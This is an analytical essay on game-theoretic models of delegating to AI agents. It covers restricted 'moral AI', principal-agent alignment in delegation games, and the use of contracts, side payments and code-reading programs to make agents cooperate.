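*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses what happens when people choose their own agents and the choice affects which kinds of people become common. In the model, randomly matched pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each person first chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted AI, which leaves the decision to its user. Each sees which AI the other has chosen, and those with an unrestricted AI then decide whether to cooperate.

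Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see which type another person is, but everyone knows how common each type is. Over time, the type that earns higher material payoffs becomes more common.

With the running payoffs and b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to a conditional cooperator, more than the 7 she would get by defecting against a cooperator. She cooperates if she thinks the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Without any AI, if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 3, even when two conditional cooperators meet.

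A moral AI can solve this problem because it makes its user's cooperation certain. When a conditional cooperator adopts one and meets another conditional cooperator who has an unrestricted AI, both cooperate instead of defecting, and her utility rises from 3 to 8. When she meets a selfish person, her utility falls from 3 to 2. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first user gains on average when 5x > 1 − x, so adoption starts once x exceeds 1/6.

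Not all conditional cooperators use a moral AI. If they all did, everyone with an unrestricted AI would be selfish. A conditional cooperator could then switch to the unrestricted AI, still cooperate with every moral AI she met, and defend herself against selfish people. For x between 1/6 and 1/2, the equilibrium share of conditional cooperators who use a moral AI is 1 − (1 − x)/(5x). Selfish people never use one, because it would stop them from exploiting others.

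When a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 per cent of them use a moral AI.

| Type and AI | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, moral AI | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Conditional cooperator, unrestricted AI | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| Selfish, unrestricted AI | 0.67 | 3.8 |

The population earns 3.59 on average, compared with 3 without AI, but selfish people get most of the gain. Conditional cooperators average 3.16 and gradually become rarer. Once they fall below a third of the population, users of a moral AI earn less than 3, which everyone would earn without it. They accept this because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. As x approaches 1/6, adoption falls to zero and everyone defects again.

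Ao and Wu call the moral AI self-liquidating. Without it, a population that began with one-third conditional cooperators would have kept that share, because everyone would have earned the same. The AI produces some cooperation for a while but halves that share. If more than half the population starts as conditional cooperators, there can be several equilibria, but selfish people earn more in all of them.

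The moral AI in this model can never answer defection with defection, so it is easier to exploit than the *homo moralis* agent that copies its opponent's move. The results also assume that material payoffs determine which preferences spread, but people may acquire their preferences in other ways. Even without this evolutionary assumption, only people who already care about cooperation adopt the restricted AI when they cannot refuse a match.

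### Who can see the restriction, and who can refuse to play

The moral AI helps its user only if others know that it is moral. Ao and Wu give the example of an industry protocol under which software agents publish an "Agent Card" stating their provider, version and capabilities. The card does not yet certify what an agent will refuse to do.

Suppose each person notices the other's AI only with probability ρ. In the example with b = 3, if ρ is greater than 1/3, adoption now requires x to be above 1/(6ρ). At ρ = 1/2, this cutoff is 1/3, and a population that starts there never adopts the moral AI, so it keeps its conditional cooperators but also goes on defecting. Better visibility lowers the cutoff, which extends cooperation to populations with fewer conditional cooperators but also lets selection against them continue for longer.

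A restriction that occasionally fails has the opposite effect on adoption. If others can see the moral AI but it lets its user defect 20 per cent of the time, the cutoff falls from 1/6 to 1/7, because the user still benefits from others' trust and can sometimes protect herself. Adoption therefore lasts longer, and the population ends up with even fewer conditional cooperators.

The outlook can improve if people can refuse to play after seeing the other's AI. Suppose each gets 2.5 if either refuses. In one equilibrium, everyone, including the selfish, uses a moral AI and refuses anyone who does not. All of them earn 5, so neither type has an advantage. In other equilibria, conditional cooperators use moral AIs and refuse the selfish, who use unrestricted AIs and defect against each other. If 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, they earn 2.75 on average and the selfish earn 2.95,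 because cooperators rarely find a partner they will accept. The right to refuse can therefore extend selection against cooperators to populations where nobody would otherwise have adopted the moral AI.

### Serving a principal and cooperating with other agents

A principal could lose out because its agent fails to serve it or because the agents fail to work together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate these problems by describing two games with the same moves, one with the agents' objectives and the other with the principals' payoffs.

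They measure four things on scales from 0 to 1. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, and individual capability is how well the agent pursues its own preferences. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are. Collective capability is how far the agents get, by any means, from their worst equilibrium towards the greatest total payoff. Any combination of the four is possible.

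Agents that each serve their own principal perfectly can leave every principal worse off than if the agents had cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 101, R = 100, P = 1 and S = 0, such agents earn each principal 1 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs.

Altruism improves one kind of alignment but worsens the other. The table applies the measures from their experiments to the running dilemma, assuming each principal cares only about its own payoff.

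| Agents' altruism, α | Alignment with own principal | Alignment between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Two agents with α = 2/3 can sustain mutual cooperation and earn their principals 5 each, although neither shares its principal's preferences. Two selfish agents with a binding agreement can also earn their principals 5 each while remaining perfectly aligned with them, and their collective capability is 1 instead of 0. The comparison changes if a principal is altruistic, because a selfish agent would then not share its preferences.

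The framework of Sourbut and colleagues measures how much a prosocial objective reduces alignment. It does not determine whether a principal would accept that reduction, because they do not analyse how principals respond to one another's choice of agent.

### Leaving objectives to the principals

Many researchers on cooperation between AI systems would rather increase the agents' collective capability than change what the agents want. Dafoe and colleagues define the field so that it takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. They leave the relationship between an agent and its principal to alignment research and concentrate on problems between principals. They argue that when preferences are fixed, it is fairly clear what counts as an improvement in a given group's joint welfare. This definition limits the field's scope and is not an argument that altruistic objectives do harm.

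The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, aims to improve AI's "cooperative intelligence" for the benefit of all, and has not ruled out changing agents' dispositions. In *4 Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its curriculum, students consider how effective and practical it is to train tendencies into agents to make them more cooperative. The foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists altruism, impartiality and exploitability among the properties that researchers should study. It also mentions evidence that agents use shared resources more sustainably when they consider "What if everybody does that?" But it does not claim that any property on the list is desirable, since this depends on an agent's other properties and on where the agent is used.

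Contracts show why principals might leave their agents' objectives alone. In the running dilemma, suppose both principals agree that an agent that defects must pay the other side 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 4.5 instead of 7, so selfish agents cooperate and both principals earn 5, as they would with two altruists. If one agent defects anyway, the other's principal still gets 4.5 instead of 2. A principal that rejects the contract loses nothing, because its agent can still defect and earn 3.

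Side payments can also compensate a principal for a sacrifice. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving vehicles that choose between a motorway and a beach road. A vehicle gets 6 from the motorway if it is alone there and 3 if both take it. It gets 2 from the beach road if it is alone there and nothing if both take it. Two selfish vehicles take the motorway and get 3 each. If each vehicle values outcomes as its passenger does, an altruist with α of at least 1/3 leaves the motorway to the other vehicle, but its own passenger then gets 2 while the other gets 6. If the motorway passenger pays the other passenger 2, both get 4. With this payment, neither vehicle has to be altruistic or compare its passenger's payoff with the other's, as an altruist must.

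If agents can read each other's code, they may not need a court. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two copies always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. In the running dilemma, the program earns its principal 5 against a copy and 2.99 against a constant defector. If one principal switched to a constant defector while the other kept the program, the one who switched would earn 3.04 instead of 5, so a purely selfish principal has good reason to use the program. In Ao and Wu's basic model, by contrast, no selfish person would use the moral AI.

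The objection to prosocial objectives is therefore that an agent with them gives away what its principal could have traded. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, a sacrifice the principal does not want is a control problem, even if it raises total welfare. Prosocial objectives also expose the principal to exploitation, which can largely be prevented by a good contract or a program that copies the other party's move.

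### Outsiders, threats and missing contracts

Better means of cooperation do not protect outsiders, though. If the two selfish firms in the pricing example could sign an enforceable agreement, they would charge 1. Altruists with α = 1/2 that ignored customers would charge only 0.8, and altruists that counted them would charge 0.5. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that people can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that some of these skills are closely related to coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly notes that commitment can support a mutually beneficial agreement or a coercive threat, so it favours work that advances the beneficial uses more than the harmful ones. An agent's objectives still matter, because they affect which agreements and threats it would choose to make.

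Bargaining can also fail when both sides would gain from a deal. Any payment between 1 and 3 makes both passengers better off than if they shared the motorway, but each prefers a different end of that range. If one vehicle will not pay more than 1.5 and the other will not accept less than 2.5, both take the motorway. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn of the same problem in repeated games and other settings with many equilibria. Each agent may play its part in the equilibrium that slightly favours its own side, and the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

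People affected by a decision often cannot bargain over it. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb cannot sign a contract with an approaching car, and people not yet born cannot pay a firm to pollute less. Where people can pay, side payments give more influence to those with more money. An altruistic objective can include people who have no agent, no money and no knowledge of the decision.

Between full enforcement and none, altruism and contracts can support each other. Suppose a court in the running dilemma detects a defection only half the time, and the most a principal can afford to pay is 3. The expected penalty is then 1.5. A selfish agent that expects cooperation still prefers to defect, since 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 is more than 5. An altruist counts the other side's loss as well as its own gain, so the expected penalty f needed to sustain mutual cooperation falls to

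f = (2 − 3α)/(1 − α)

The smallest penalty that deters defection is 2 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent with α = 1/2. With a penalty of 1.5, α = 1/3 is enough to deter defection, whereas without a contract α would have to be 2/3. The contract also protects the altruist's principal, which gets 3.5 on average instead of 2 if the other agent defects.

Two principals could also sign a contract to each deploy an agent with α = 0.7, and let an auditor check the agents in use. Each principal would earn 5 in the running dilemma instead of 3, and the agents would also consider each other's interests in situations that the contract did not foresee. But two competing firms could sign the same kind of contract and instruct their agents to count each other's profits but not their customers' losses. A regulator would therefore need to know whose payoffs the agents count and how much weight those payoffs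 get.
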